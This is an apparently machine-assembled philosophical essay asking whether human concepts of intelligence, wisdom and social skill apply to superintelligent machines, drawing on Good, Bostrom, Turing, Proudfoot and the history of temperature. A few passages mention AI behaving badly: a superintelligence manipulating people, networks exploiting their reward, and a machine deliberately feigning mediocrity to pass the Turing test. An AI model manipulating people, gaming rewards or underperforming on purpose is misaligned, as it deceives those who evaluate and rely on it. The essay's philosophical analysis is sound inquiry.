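# Can human concepts of intelligence describe machines that surpass humans in social skill and wisdom?

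## What superintelligence is said to be, and why the word may fail

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. The word mostly comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), usually among people who want to know when a superintelligent machine will be built and whether it will be dangerous.

People learned what intelligence is from other people, and psychologists developed their intelligence tests by trying them out on people. People also learned what "socially skilled" and "wise" mean from one another, and an influential definition requires a superintelligence to be far more socially skilled and far wiser than anyone alive. It isn't obvious that any of these concepts applies in a definite way to a mind so far outside the human range.

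### The definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition: a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used the definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. The argument depends only on the machine's skill at engineering, and Good did not say whether "intellectual activities" includes consoling a friend or knowing when to drop a lawsuit.

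The philosopher Nick Bostrom did say. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written the year before, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and named three of the fields: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open what the thing is made of and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They are not intellects, and there are many things they do worse than a single brain. (Bostrom's example is a social one: nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

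In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's annual question, Bostrom (2009) counted social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence itself, alongside book-smarts and creativity. The definition that most people now quote is from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of ...". This definition mentions neither wisdom nor social skill. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes it with Bostrom's own qualifier, "tentatively". A second wording in the book compares the machine with the "best current human minds", which is a higher bar than "humans". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, notes that Bostrom concedes this wording is vague.

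The omission of wisdom fits Bostrom's later argument. In the 2014 book, he describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", and imagines an organisation of superbly coordinated knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. They neglect precautions against a risk to their own survival, and the organisation grows explosively for a while, then collapses. Bostrom is willing to call it a superintelligence if it is capable enough, even though it is unwise. A machine could therefore meet the 2014 definition without being wise, which the 1998 definition did not allow.

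Social skill did not drop out in the same way. The 2009 piece predicts that a superintelligence would be extremely effective at persuading and manipulating people, and it would be odd to leave dealing with others off a list of "domains of interest". Still, the 1998 definition raises the question most directly, because it works only if it makes sense to call something much wiser and much more socially skilled than the best human. A reader who prefers to keep wisdom out of the word "superintelligence" still has to explain what "wiser" would mean for such a machine.

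Recent definitions set a higher bar for superintelligence and are more explicit about which humans it must surpass. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one far above that. They acknowledge that the human level changes, since people with better tools can do more. Humans could even match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. To rule this out, the report fixes the comparison by requiring that ASI reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This standard requires ASI to outperform an entire research field, whereas Bostrom in 1998 used the scientific community only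 as an example of something that is not a superintelligence.

That comparison makes good sense for a proof or a vaccine, but less sense for deciding whether to forgive a brother. It's hard to say what ten thousand experts would produce on that question in ten years, or why it should be better than the advice one sensible relative could give in an evening.

None of this is remote. By December 2026, AI systems had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues list all three achievements but none in social skill or wisdom.

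### Faster, more, better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, illustrates the difference with a baker, who can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones.

*Speed superintelligence* does whatever a human intellect can do, only faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It reads a book in seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of thinking. At a million times the original speed, one working day equals roughly a thousand years of thinking.

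*Collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive on MegaEarth at once.

Neither of these strains the concept of intelligence very much. Both descriptions combine human work with a number, so anyone who understands "a PhD thesis" and "an afternoon" understands the claim. This holds even for social skill. Wilks suspects that a superfast diplomat would not be very successful, and that may be right, but it's clear what such a diplomat would be. A diplomat at ten thousand times human speed has five and a half hours to think about a reply while the other side takes two seconds to draw breath. We don't know whether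 the extra hours would make the reply more tactful, but we can ask that question in ordinary human terms.

The number counts hours or workers, though, not achievements, so one can know exactly how many Einsteins MegaEarth has without knowing what they would get done. A commenter on the reading-group post objects that the world may have a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in Vienna's great days, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. Others reply that, in science, earlier generations made the easy discoveries.

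*Quality superintelligence* is a mind at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A machine slowed to human speed could therefore still be superintelligent, which is a problem for the proposal in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) to keep machines at human level by restricting their hardware. Conversely, Wilks sees no reason to expect that a great deal of speed would ever lead to quality.

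Bostrom calls the idea "somewhat murky" because nobody has experience of intelligence above the upper end of the human range. He illustrates it instead with other animals and with narrow deficits in people. Chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants have no complex language and make few long-term plans. Neither slow brains nor small groups fully explain this, so something about the human brain must be different. Among people, someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but is otherwise normal, and some autistic people have striking difficulties with social cognition but do well elsewhere. Particular talents therefore depend on particular circuitry, and there may be talents no human has that would let another mind do things no human can.

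This is a good argument that such talents are possible, but it barely describes them, because both illustrations concern abilities that the person describing them already has. A human can specify what the chimpanzee lacks because the human has it, and a musical person can do the same for someone with amusia. For talents that no human has, Bostrom offers only a placeholder, some new set of mental modules with an advantage comparable to that of language.

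Descriptions of the gap between superintelligence and human intelligence have a similar problem. Bostrom describes quality superintelligence as at least as superior to human intelligence as human intelligence is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. A definition in the collection at the back of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) uses a mouse for the comparison. Such comparisons have a definite meaning only if both gaps lie on one scale, and whether intelligence has such a scale is disputed. Without one, the mouse comparison conveys awe more than the size of the gap.

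Bostrom describes some of the features of problems that would call for such a mind. They have many interdependent parts and do not split into steps that people can verify one at a time, so adding workers doesn't help. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and a large team of mediocre writers probably could not have produced it. Bostrom mentions artistic creation, strategy and perhaps philosophy. Social skill and wisdom seem to belong on the same list, since having many mediocre friends is no substitute for having a good one.

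### The argument from human calibration

The worry about the word can take the form of an argument. This is a reconstruction, and none of the writers above puts it quite this way. Call it the argument from human calibration:

1. The concept of intelligence gets its content from human cases.
2. A concept with such content does not apply determinately far beyond those cases.
3. A machine far better than humans in social skill and wisdom lies far beyond them.

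So the concept of intelligence does not determinately describe such a machine.

A word applies *determinately* when its meaning and the facts together settle whether it applies. "North of" works for any two towns, but there is no answer to whether the Moon is north of Paris in the same sense, and more astronomy would not supply one. People learned "heavier than" from stones and sacks of grain, but it also applies determinately to stars.

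Premise 1 is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the threshold for superintelligence is human. Every definition above sets its *threshold* by human beings: any man however clever, the best human brains, ten thousand experts. That does not show that the *content* of the concept is human. "Hotter than a human body" also has a human threshold, but temperature is not a human concept in any interesting sense. A defender of the premise has to show that the meaning of "intelligent", and not only the threshold, comes from the human examples. The concept may also have more than one content. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism forum, finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book, and the premise could be true of one and false of another. If wisdom and social skill are not simply parts of intelligence, each needs its own version of the premise.

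The argument needs "far beyond" to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and it is not clear that it does. Distance alone usually makes a case clearer. "Bald" has borderline cases, but a man with no hair isn't one of them. Likewise, a machine that was merely further along in the direction in which wise people already differ from foolish ones should be the clearest example of wisdom. So premise 2 is plausible only if "far beyond" means different in kind, as the Moon differs from a town. But premise 3 starts from "far better", which is a difference in degree, and the argument doesn't yet explain how a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Quality superintelligence is supposed to be different in kind from the outset, so the argument applies to it but hardly at all to a fast diplomat.

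Superintelligence perhaps could not differ totally from human intelligence, since the definitions all require success at things that humans do or care about. Good wondered in passing whether some whales might be ultraintelligent, since one species has perhaps three times as many neurons as a human being. By Good's own definition they can't be, because whales do not design machines. Bostrom grants that a zebrafish has an excellent intelligence for being a zebrafish, but focuses on "humanly relevant" tasks. A superintelligent machine might still do these tasks in a very unhuman way, and have an unhuman pattern of strengths and failures, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues AI systems do.

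Premise 3 is also odd because it describes the machine as "far better than humans in social skill and wisdom", which is the sort of description that the conclusion calls indeterminate. A critic could say that the argument undermines itself. It survives if we treat it as a reduction to absurdity. Suppose that some machine were determinately far wiser than any human. Then it would lie far beyond the human cases, so no concept with human content would apply to it determinately. "Wiser" is such a concept, so this contradicts the supposition. Therefore no machine is ever determinately far wiser than us. It does not follow that every machine is determinately *not* wiser, or that no such machine could exist and do whatever it does.

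*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, by Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, defends a similar but distinct view. Vallor argues that "superhuman" means "human, but more so", as with Superman, who has magnified human powers and feelings. Nobody talks about superhuman cheetahs, although cheetahs outrun everybody. AI systems, in Vallor's view, lack consciousness and empathy, so completing more tasks than people do does not make a system more of what people are. This is only partly right about usage, since people do call chess programs superhuman and everyone understands them. The more important difference is that Vallor calls the description false, which requires the word to have a definite enough meaning to be wrong about these systems. The calibration argument, if it works, would count against Vallor's verdict as much as against Bostrom's prediction, at least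 once the machines are strange enough.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the word is meaningful even if nobody can define it. In thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none, and "intelligence" is a label for whatever it is about human brains that explains the difference. People can be harmed by something they don't understand, as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. The page applies the label to what a system can do and sets aside how the system does it. This seems right as a reply to anyone who hopes that a machine will be harmless because its intelligence is badly defined. It also works well wherever people agree on which abilities count. The page includes "social manipulation" among these, and its results can be counted, but it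 is less clear what the countable results of wisdom would be.

### What "meaningfully describe" may require

Part of the difficulty is that "can human concepts meaningfully describe such a machine?" combines several questions. Someone who considers it meaningful to claim that a machine is wiser than any human might require any of the following.

- **Truth.** The claim is true or false at all. "The Moon is north of Paris" is neither.
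- **Ranking.** The claim puts the machine above the humans, and the same concept could put two such machines in order.
- **Magnitude.** There is an answer to how much wiser the machine is.
- **Prediction.** Knowing that the claim is true tells one something about what the machine would do.
- **Checking.** Humans could find out whether the claim is true.

Ranking, measuring, checking and predicting are separate abilities, and we can often do one without another. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, but that ranking alone does not tell them how much harder diamond is than quartz. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the day he died was odd or even, though nobody will ever check. Prediction can also be partial. A chess player facing a strong program can predict the result with great confidence but cannot predict the moves. Similarly, people could predict that following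 a wiser adviser's advice tends to turn out well without predicting what the advice will be.

Some of these claims also depend on others. We can't say how much more intelligent a machine is than a human without ranking them, and both ranking and checking require that the comparison be true or false. An argument that the comparison is neither true nor false would therefore rule out ranking, magnitude and checking, while an argument against magnitude alone would still allow ranking.

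Many familiar complaints about superintelligence are arguments against only one of these. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never offers a definition of intelligence that anyone could quantify. If so, nobody can say how much more intelligent the machine is, but it may still be more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar but milder point, that it's not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor. Good did have a unit. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds at least, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times that, though he cautioned that the sign was uncertain. But this unit measures what the machine is worth to the world, so it would not distinguish a very wise machine from a merely very useful one.

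Bostrom remarks that nobody has experience of minds above the human range. This mainly makes descriptions of such minds hard to check, and the minds hard to imagine in detail, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false. The question "compared to which humans?" makes it hard to rank machines against people. Genewein and colleagues solve this by specifying the humans, the years and the technology, at least for the kinds of problem that ten thousand experts could help with.

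The argument from human calibration concerns whether our descriptions of these machines are true, so it would do the most damage if it succeeded. Even then, we could still make some predictions. Someone who had watched a machine settle forty disputes, and had seen the settlements hold, could reasonably expect the next one to hold too, without calling the machine "wise".

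## How far the concept of intelligence depends on human judges

Premise 1 of the argument from human calibration is that the concept of intelligence gets its content from human cases. That would be true in a strong sense if human reactions were part of what "intelligent" means, and Alan Turing seems to have thought that they are. In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, we are little tempted to "imagine intelligence". The same machine may therefore seem intelligent to one person but not to another who has found out its rules.

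Right after this remark, the report describes a chess experiment, the first version of what people now call the Turing test. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) treats the experiment as a key to understanding the remark. Hardly anyone had access to a computer in 1948, so Turing used a "paper machine", a set of rules that a person carries out with pencil and paper. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works the paper machine, and is preferably both a mathematician and a chess player so that the work goes fairly fast. C plays an opponent in another room, who is either A or the machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing had tried something like this and reported "a definite feeling" of playing against something alive.

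B, by contrast, knows exactly why the machine moved its bishop, because B has just worked out the move by hand. If Turing's remark is right, the machine should seem more intelligent to C than to B, although both see the same moves.

The remark could mean only that every judgement needs a judge, but then it's odd that Turing singled out intelligence. It could also be a warning that our feelings about machines mislead us. The philosopher Peter Millican reads it in roughly this way, as a remark about overcoming prejudice. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, rejects both readings. A machine succeeds in Turing's test by getting a human observer to imagine intelligence in it, so Turing can hardly have regarded imagining it as a mistake. Proudfoot concludes that our response is part of the concept of intelligence.

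### Looking red and looking intelligent

Philosophers call a concept *response-dependent* if whether it applies to a thing depends partly on how suitable observers respond to that thing. Colour is the usual example. On a response-dependent account, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers under normal conditions. This doesn't make colour a matter of opinion. A ripe tomato looks nearly black under blue light, but it is still red, because blue light is not a normal condition. Weight is not response-dependent, since a stone would be just as heavy if it felt light to everybody.

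The main difficulty is specifying which observers and conditions are normal without making the account trivial. If "normal observers" just means "those who see red things as red", the formula is true but uninformative. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, calls such formulas "whatever-it-takes" formulations, a term borrowed from the philosopher Crispin Wright.

Proudfoot's general formula for intelligence, modelled on the one for colour, is that a thing is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal (or ideal) observers under normal (or ideal) conditions. Proudfoot finds a much narrower criterion in Turing, that a computer is intelligent *if*, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

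In that game, from Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to work out which is which. The computer does well if it fools interrogators as often as a man does when pretending to be a woman. "Unrestricted" means that they can talk about almost anything, and "average" rules out experts on machines. "In the actual world" excludes a machine that can only be imagined, one that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Turing's colleague Max Newman pointed out that a real computer would need billions of years to choose its chess moves by going through every possible variation.

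The change from "if and only if" to "if" matters a great deal for premise 1, because showing that nothing counts as intelligent without human approval requires the general formula, which Turing never stated. Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and fail the game, so appearing intelligent to an interrogator is one way to qualify, but there may be others. In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014), however, Proudfoot wrote that an intelligent entity "must appear intelligent", and that no property independent of human responses is enough. These claims fit together only if some other human response can replace the interrogator's, and it isn't clear what that would be.

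### Is intelligence like red or like water?

Wheeler agrees that Turing had a response-dependent view of intelligence, but thinks Proudfoot attributes the wrong kind to Turing. On what Wheeler calls the *transparency* model, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. On the *reference-fixing* model, our responses only pick out the thing we are talking about, and its underlying nature settles what else counts. For example, people first identified water by how it looks, tastes and feels, but it is water because it is H2O. A strange drop of H2O in Siberia that never looked or felt like water would still be water. Conversely, fool's gold looks like gold but isn't gold.

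Wheeler takes the underlying nature of intelligence to be a computational profile, some pattern of information processing that brains and machines could share despite being made of different materials. An interrogator who judges a machine intelligent can withdraw that judgement if engineers later find that the machine lacks the profile.

Wheeler has two main objections to the transparency model. The first concerns an AI expert who declares a program unintelligent because they understand it too well to be impressed. Turing presumably thought that such an expert could be wrong. But on the transparency model, the expert is wrong only because the average interrogator disagrees, and it seems strange that knowing less should confer authority. The second objection is that the model may be circular, because judging that something is intelligent is itself an exercise of intelligence. Explaining redness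 by the sensation of red avoids this problem, since the sensation isn't itself red.

The circularity is perhaps less serious than it looks, and Wheeler presents it as a threat rather than a refutation. In the imitation game, "appears intelligent" means that interrogators mistake the machine for the human at a certain rate, and we can count those mistakes without using the word "intelligent". But the game then measures how well a machine passes for human.

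Proudfoot's 2022 paper postpones a reply to Wheeler until a later paper. Earlier writings differ. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* says that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact that something is intelligent. The 2014 paper says that intelligence is nonetheless real, because it also depends on the qualities of the thing being judged.

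Bernardo Gonçalves, another critic, argues that a verdict is objective only if it depends solely on the object, as measured by a scientific instrument. Proudfoot answers that "objective" can also mean free from personal bias, and that Turing designed the game with this in mind. The interrogator can't see the machine, so the machine isn't penalised for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator also questions a person in parallel, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should help both players equally. In early contests modelled on Turing's game, interrogators were so afraid of being fooled that they would rather mistake a human for a machine than the reverse.

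Shlomo Danziger holds that, for Turing, a machine is intelligent when society perceives it that way. But Proudfoot points out that Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines think. Turing also noticed that when a machine manages something difficult, people tend to say that it didn't require thinking after all. In 1996, after the chess computer Deep Blue showed its strength against Garry Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

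These are good replies to the charge that any judgment of intelligence is as good as any other, but they do not make the concept any less dependent on human judges. A verdict can be free of personal quirks and still depend on quirks that all humans share, which are the subject of premise 1.

The disagreement with Wheeler therefore bears on premise 1 as well as on how to read Turing. If intelligence is like red, premise 1 is true in its strongest form, because intelligence consists entirely in how people (or some people) respond. If it is like water, humans were only the first samples, and a machine could have the same underlying nature to a far greater degree than any human. The weakness of the second view is that nobody has yet found a computational profile that makes a system intelligent, whereas chemists have found that water is H2O.

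### A machine that surpasses its judges

Even if the general formula is right and intelligence is like red, the formula doesn't cover degrees of intelligence. A computer that fools its interrogators more often than the man does is a better impostor, but not necessarily more intelligent. Proudfoot suggests making the game harder in stages, with a child as the human player at first and an adult later. This gives a rough scale, but it stops at the most capable adult player.

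One could define intelligence comparatively, so that one thing is more intelligent than another if it appears so to suitable judges. This kind of definition works for colour, because people can see which of two tomatoes is redder. But two machines that are both far above their judges may look equally intelligent to them. Both would then count as intelligent, but neither would count as more intelligent than the other, even if one could solve every problem the other could and a thousand more.

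A mind could also be too strange to seem intelligent to anyone. Turing said that we see no intelligence where there seems to be little underlying plan, and a superior machine's plan might be too long or too odd for us to make out. A strong chess program's quiet pawn move, for example, can look pointless to a beginner until fifteen moves later. Under the general formula, a machine whose behavior always looked pointless to us would not be intelligent, whereas under Turing's narrower criterion, its failure would leave the question open. A defender of the formula can appeal to *ideal* judges, who would follow the plan, but such judges might not be human. And if "ideal" just means "sees intelligence wherever it exists", the formula becomes one of Wright's trivial formulas.

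Turing's other condition, predictability, raises the opposite problem. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that once we see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". A superintelligence that could predict people from the state of their neurons might see all human thought that way. If its judgement counts, humans are not intelligent. If only human judgement counts, humans are intelligent by human standards but perhaps not by the machine's, and there is no further fact about who is right. Both conclusions are hard to believe, because Einstein's work on relativity would have been no less intelligent if somebody had been able to foresee it.

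There are different ways to predict someone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Wheeler cites as a possible ally of response-dependence, held that to have beliefs is just to be "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy", which means by crediting a thing with beliefs and aims. Anyone who predicts that a good accountant will find the missing invoice is relying on the accountant's intelligence, so this kind of predictability can't count against it. We lose the temptation to see intelligence when we can predict a thing from its rules or wiring, without considering beliefs and aims. Even then, losing the temptation may reflect the observer's feelings more than the thing itself, since a superior observer could know all about our wiring and still notice that we solve problems.

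These consequences make the transparency model look wrong for intelligence, whatever Turing intended. The water model avoids them because a thing's nature doesn't change when someone predicts its behavior or fails to understand it.

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that the imitation game has always targeted the average mind rather than exceptional ones, and average people make mistakes. In 1943, Turing reportedly told colleagues at Bell Laboratories, "All I'm after is just a mediocre brain", and gave the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company as an example. Turing expected a successful machine to give some wrong answers on purpose. In practical tests in 2008 and 2012, judges often recognized the machines by their perfect spelling. At a 1991 contest, judges repeatedly mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

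Kabbach quotes Gary Fostel's imagined example of an alien robot that has absorbed all of Earth's libraries, media and daily conversations, and is superior to any human in intellectual work. Fostel expects the robot to fail the Turing test because no human being is anything like it. Kabbach also cites a 2025 study by Restrepo Echavarría in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, failed the test for being "too smart".

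The results for that model conflict, since Jones and Bergen reported in 2024 that people could not tell it from a human. Kabbach grants in any case that developers could train a model to make ordinary mistakes. A superintelligence with enough social skill could presumably play a mediocre telephone executive convincingly. It would then pass, but get no credit for anything it does better than a telephone executive.

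Kabbach also separates two senses of "intelligent". Turing used it to mean "able to think", which nearly everyone is. A parent who calls a child intelligent usually means that the child is cleverer than most, a ranking sense that Kabbach traces to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. "Superintelligence" uses the ranking sense, so even a perfect account of how human judges decide whether something thinks would not explain what makes one thinker superior to another.

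### Unfair comparisons

Human judges can also go wrong by holding machines to the wrong standard. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging language models by human standards without good reason. They distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a test, from *competence*, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A nervous student can fail an exam on material they know, and a machine can similarly fail a test despite having the competence to pass it.

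Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the verb has to agree with a subject many words back. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human subjects had faced. The original comparison had therefore partly measured the effect of practice.

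A different mistake is to dismiss a machine's success because it doesn't do the task the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". In their view, whether a machine can do a task depends on how general and flexible its method is, not on whether the method resembles ours. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method, because it works for new sums. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, however many it got right.

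They consider the objection that human thinking is the only proper yardstick because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but only as a "search template", which tells researchers what to look for first without defining what something must be like to count. This seems the most reasonable version of premise 1, and it is much weaker than the original. The practical problem is that researchers who start from human addition will recognise superhuman addition in a machine, but could easily miss an ability that no human has, because they would not know to test for it.

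People can also judge nonhumans unfairly by comparing them with an inflated picture of human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner finds this sort of bias in four standard complaints about deep neural networks, the kind of AI behind language models. Critics say that the networks need too much data, break too easily, are impossible to see into, and exploit the reward instead of learning the real solution. The third complaint is the simplest example, since people can't see into one another's brains either.

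The temptation to compare machines with idealized humans must be especially strong for social skill and wisdom. A judge may compare a chatbot's clumsy condolences with those of an ideal friend, when an actual friend might have changed the subject. No machine will soon surpass a person who never loses patience and always knows what to say, but no human has ever met that standard either. The imitation game distorts the comparison in the opposite way, because a machine can lose by making too few mistakes.

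### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

These questions became a public dispute in February 2026, when *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argued that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. This definition has no sharp threshold, they say, but some cases are clear, since humans meet it and a pocket calculator doesn't. We credit other people with general intelligence based on their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They argue that current AI systems qualify by the same standard, and that many objections merely ask more of machines than of people.

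One of those objections is that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this anthropocentric. People would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and paralysis did not make the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew several critical replies. Will Conner thought it unfair to call the requirement of a body anthropocentric. As far as Conner knows, no serious expert says that intelligence requires a *human* body, and many call some molluscs intelligent. The usual reason for requiring a body is that a generally intelligent system has to respond adaptively to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story added that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. Since humans can control their limbs, an alien that could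 only send radio messages might be intelligent but lack *general* intelligence in their sense.

Conner is right that the label doesn't answer the objection. A requirement that applies to octopuses, people and robots alike has to be judged on its merits. But Conner's reply doesn't show that a body is necessary, and a system without limbs can get feedback from a computer it is programming. Story's point is harder to answer. If the definition lists human tasks, then people have decided what belongs on the list, however fairly anyone marks the answers.

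Tim Maudlin, another philosopher in the discussion, defends treating machines and people differently. He argues that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle pass any typed test, though only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. In his view, we understand intelligence first from our own case and ascribe it to others when we think they are doing something suitably similar, so the fact that a human brain produced an answer is relevant evidence, and considering it is not bias. Similarly, a quick glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery grew on a tree, unless you know that a nearby factory makes convincing imitations. When asked, Maudlin said that results alone could never be enough, however good they were.

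This seems right as a point of logic, because the table shows that output alone doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it is much weaker as an explanation of what AI systems have recently done. Somebody has to fill in the table, and nobody could have filled in the proof about fluid flow that an AI system found in 2026, because nobody knew it. Maudlin would also accept an alien made of silicon, because it had presumably evolved much as we did. So the similarity Maudlin asks for is quite loose, and it's not obvious that a machine far superior to us would lack it.

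Other critics doubt the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and calls the question a bigger problem than their answer. Kenny Easwaran, in the Daily Nous discussion, suspects that people have confused human intelligence with Turing's idea of a universal computer, which can run any program. Humans are more general than thermostats, but some animals, corporations and AI systems may just have a different range from ours, with neither being more general.

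In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) comes close to stating premise 1, writing that the concept of intelligence is reconstructed from human intelligence. Vannacci argues that nobody yet fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next word or word-piece. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, one would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

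This turns Turing's observation about predictability into a rule, but the rule could exclude humans too. If neuroscientists one day explain human behaviour completely, there will be no need to add intelligence to that explanation either. Vannacci could answer that humans still count as intelligent because the concept came from them. But then the missing explanation was never what mattered, and a machine would fail the test simply because engineers had understood it first.

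## How a concept can apply beyond the cases it was learned from

Premise 2 of the argument from human calibration is that a concept with human content does not apply determinately far beyond the human cases. This is a claim about how words work, so we can test it on words other than "intelligent". People learn most words from a few familiar examples and then apply them to very different cases. Sometimes this works, as with "heavier than", and sometimes it produces nonsense, as when "north of" is applied to the Moon. Knowing what makes the difference would help us assess the premise.

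### From warm hands to the middle of the Sun

"Hot" was first a word for a feeling, and toddlers still learn it from things like soup and radiators. The scientific concept of temperature developed from it, and astrophysicists now use temperature to describe the centre of the Sun, even though nobody will ever feel the heat there.

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept of temperature arose when people separated it from felt warmth. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. After a winter night outdoors, a metal block feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Early thermometers helped people distinguish temperature from felt warmth. In 1615, Galileo's friend Sagredo used one to show that well water is warmer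 in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. Temperature turned out to be only one of several things that affect how warm an object feels.

Thermometer makers calibrated their instruments on familiar fixed points, mainly the freezing and boiling of water, and even these took work to establish. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Granados Mateo retells this story in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, from philosopher of science Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

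Between the fixed points, thermometers disagreed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reports that when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one typically reads 44 and a water one 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly would require a thermometer one already trusted. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This was a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right.

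Measuring temperature was even harder beyond the range of the instruments. Some time between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin's thermometer read −120°F in Siberia. Mercury freezes at about −40°, so the mercury in his thermometer was already solid. Mercury thermometers also fail at high temperatures, because mercury boils and glass melts, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed another way to measure the heat of his kilns. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and in 1782 he made a scale from the shrinkage, starting at red heat.

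People wanted to know what Wedgwood's new degrees meant in Fahrenheit. To convert them, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which overlapped with mercury at the low end and with clay at the high end. He calculated that red heat was 1,077°F and that each clay degree equaled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. By this conversion, his air furnace, at 160 clay degrees, was at 1,077 + 160 × 130 = 21,877°F, about twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

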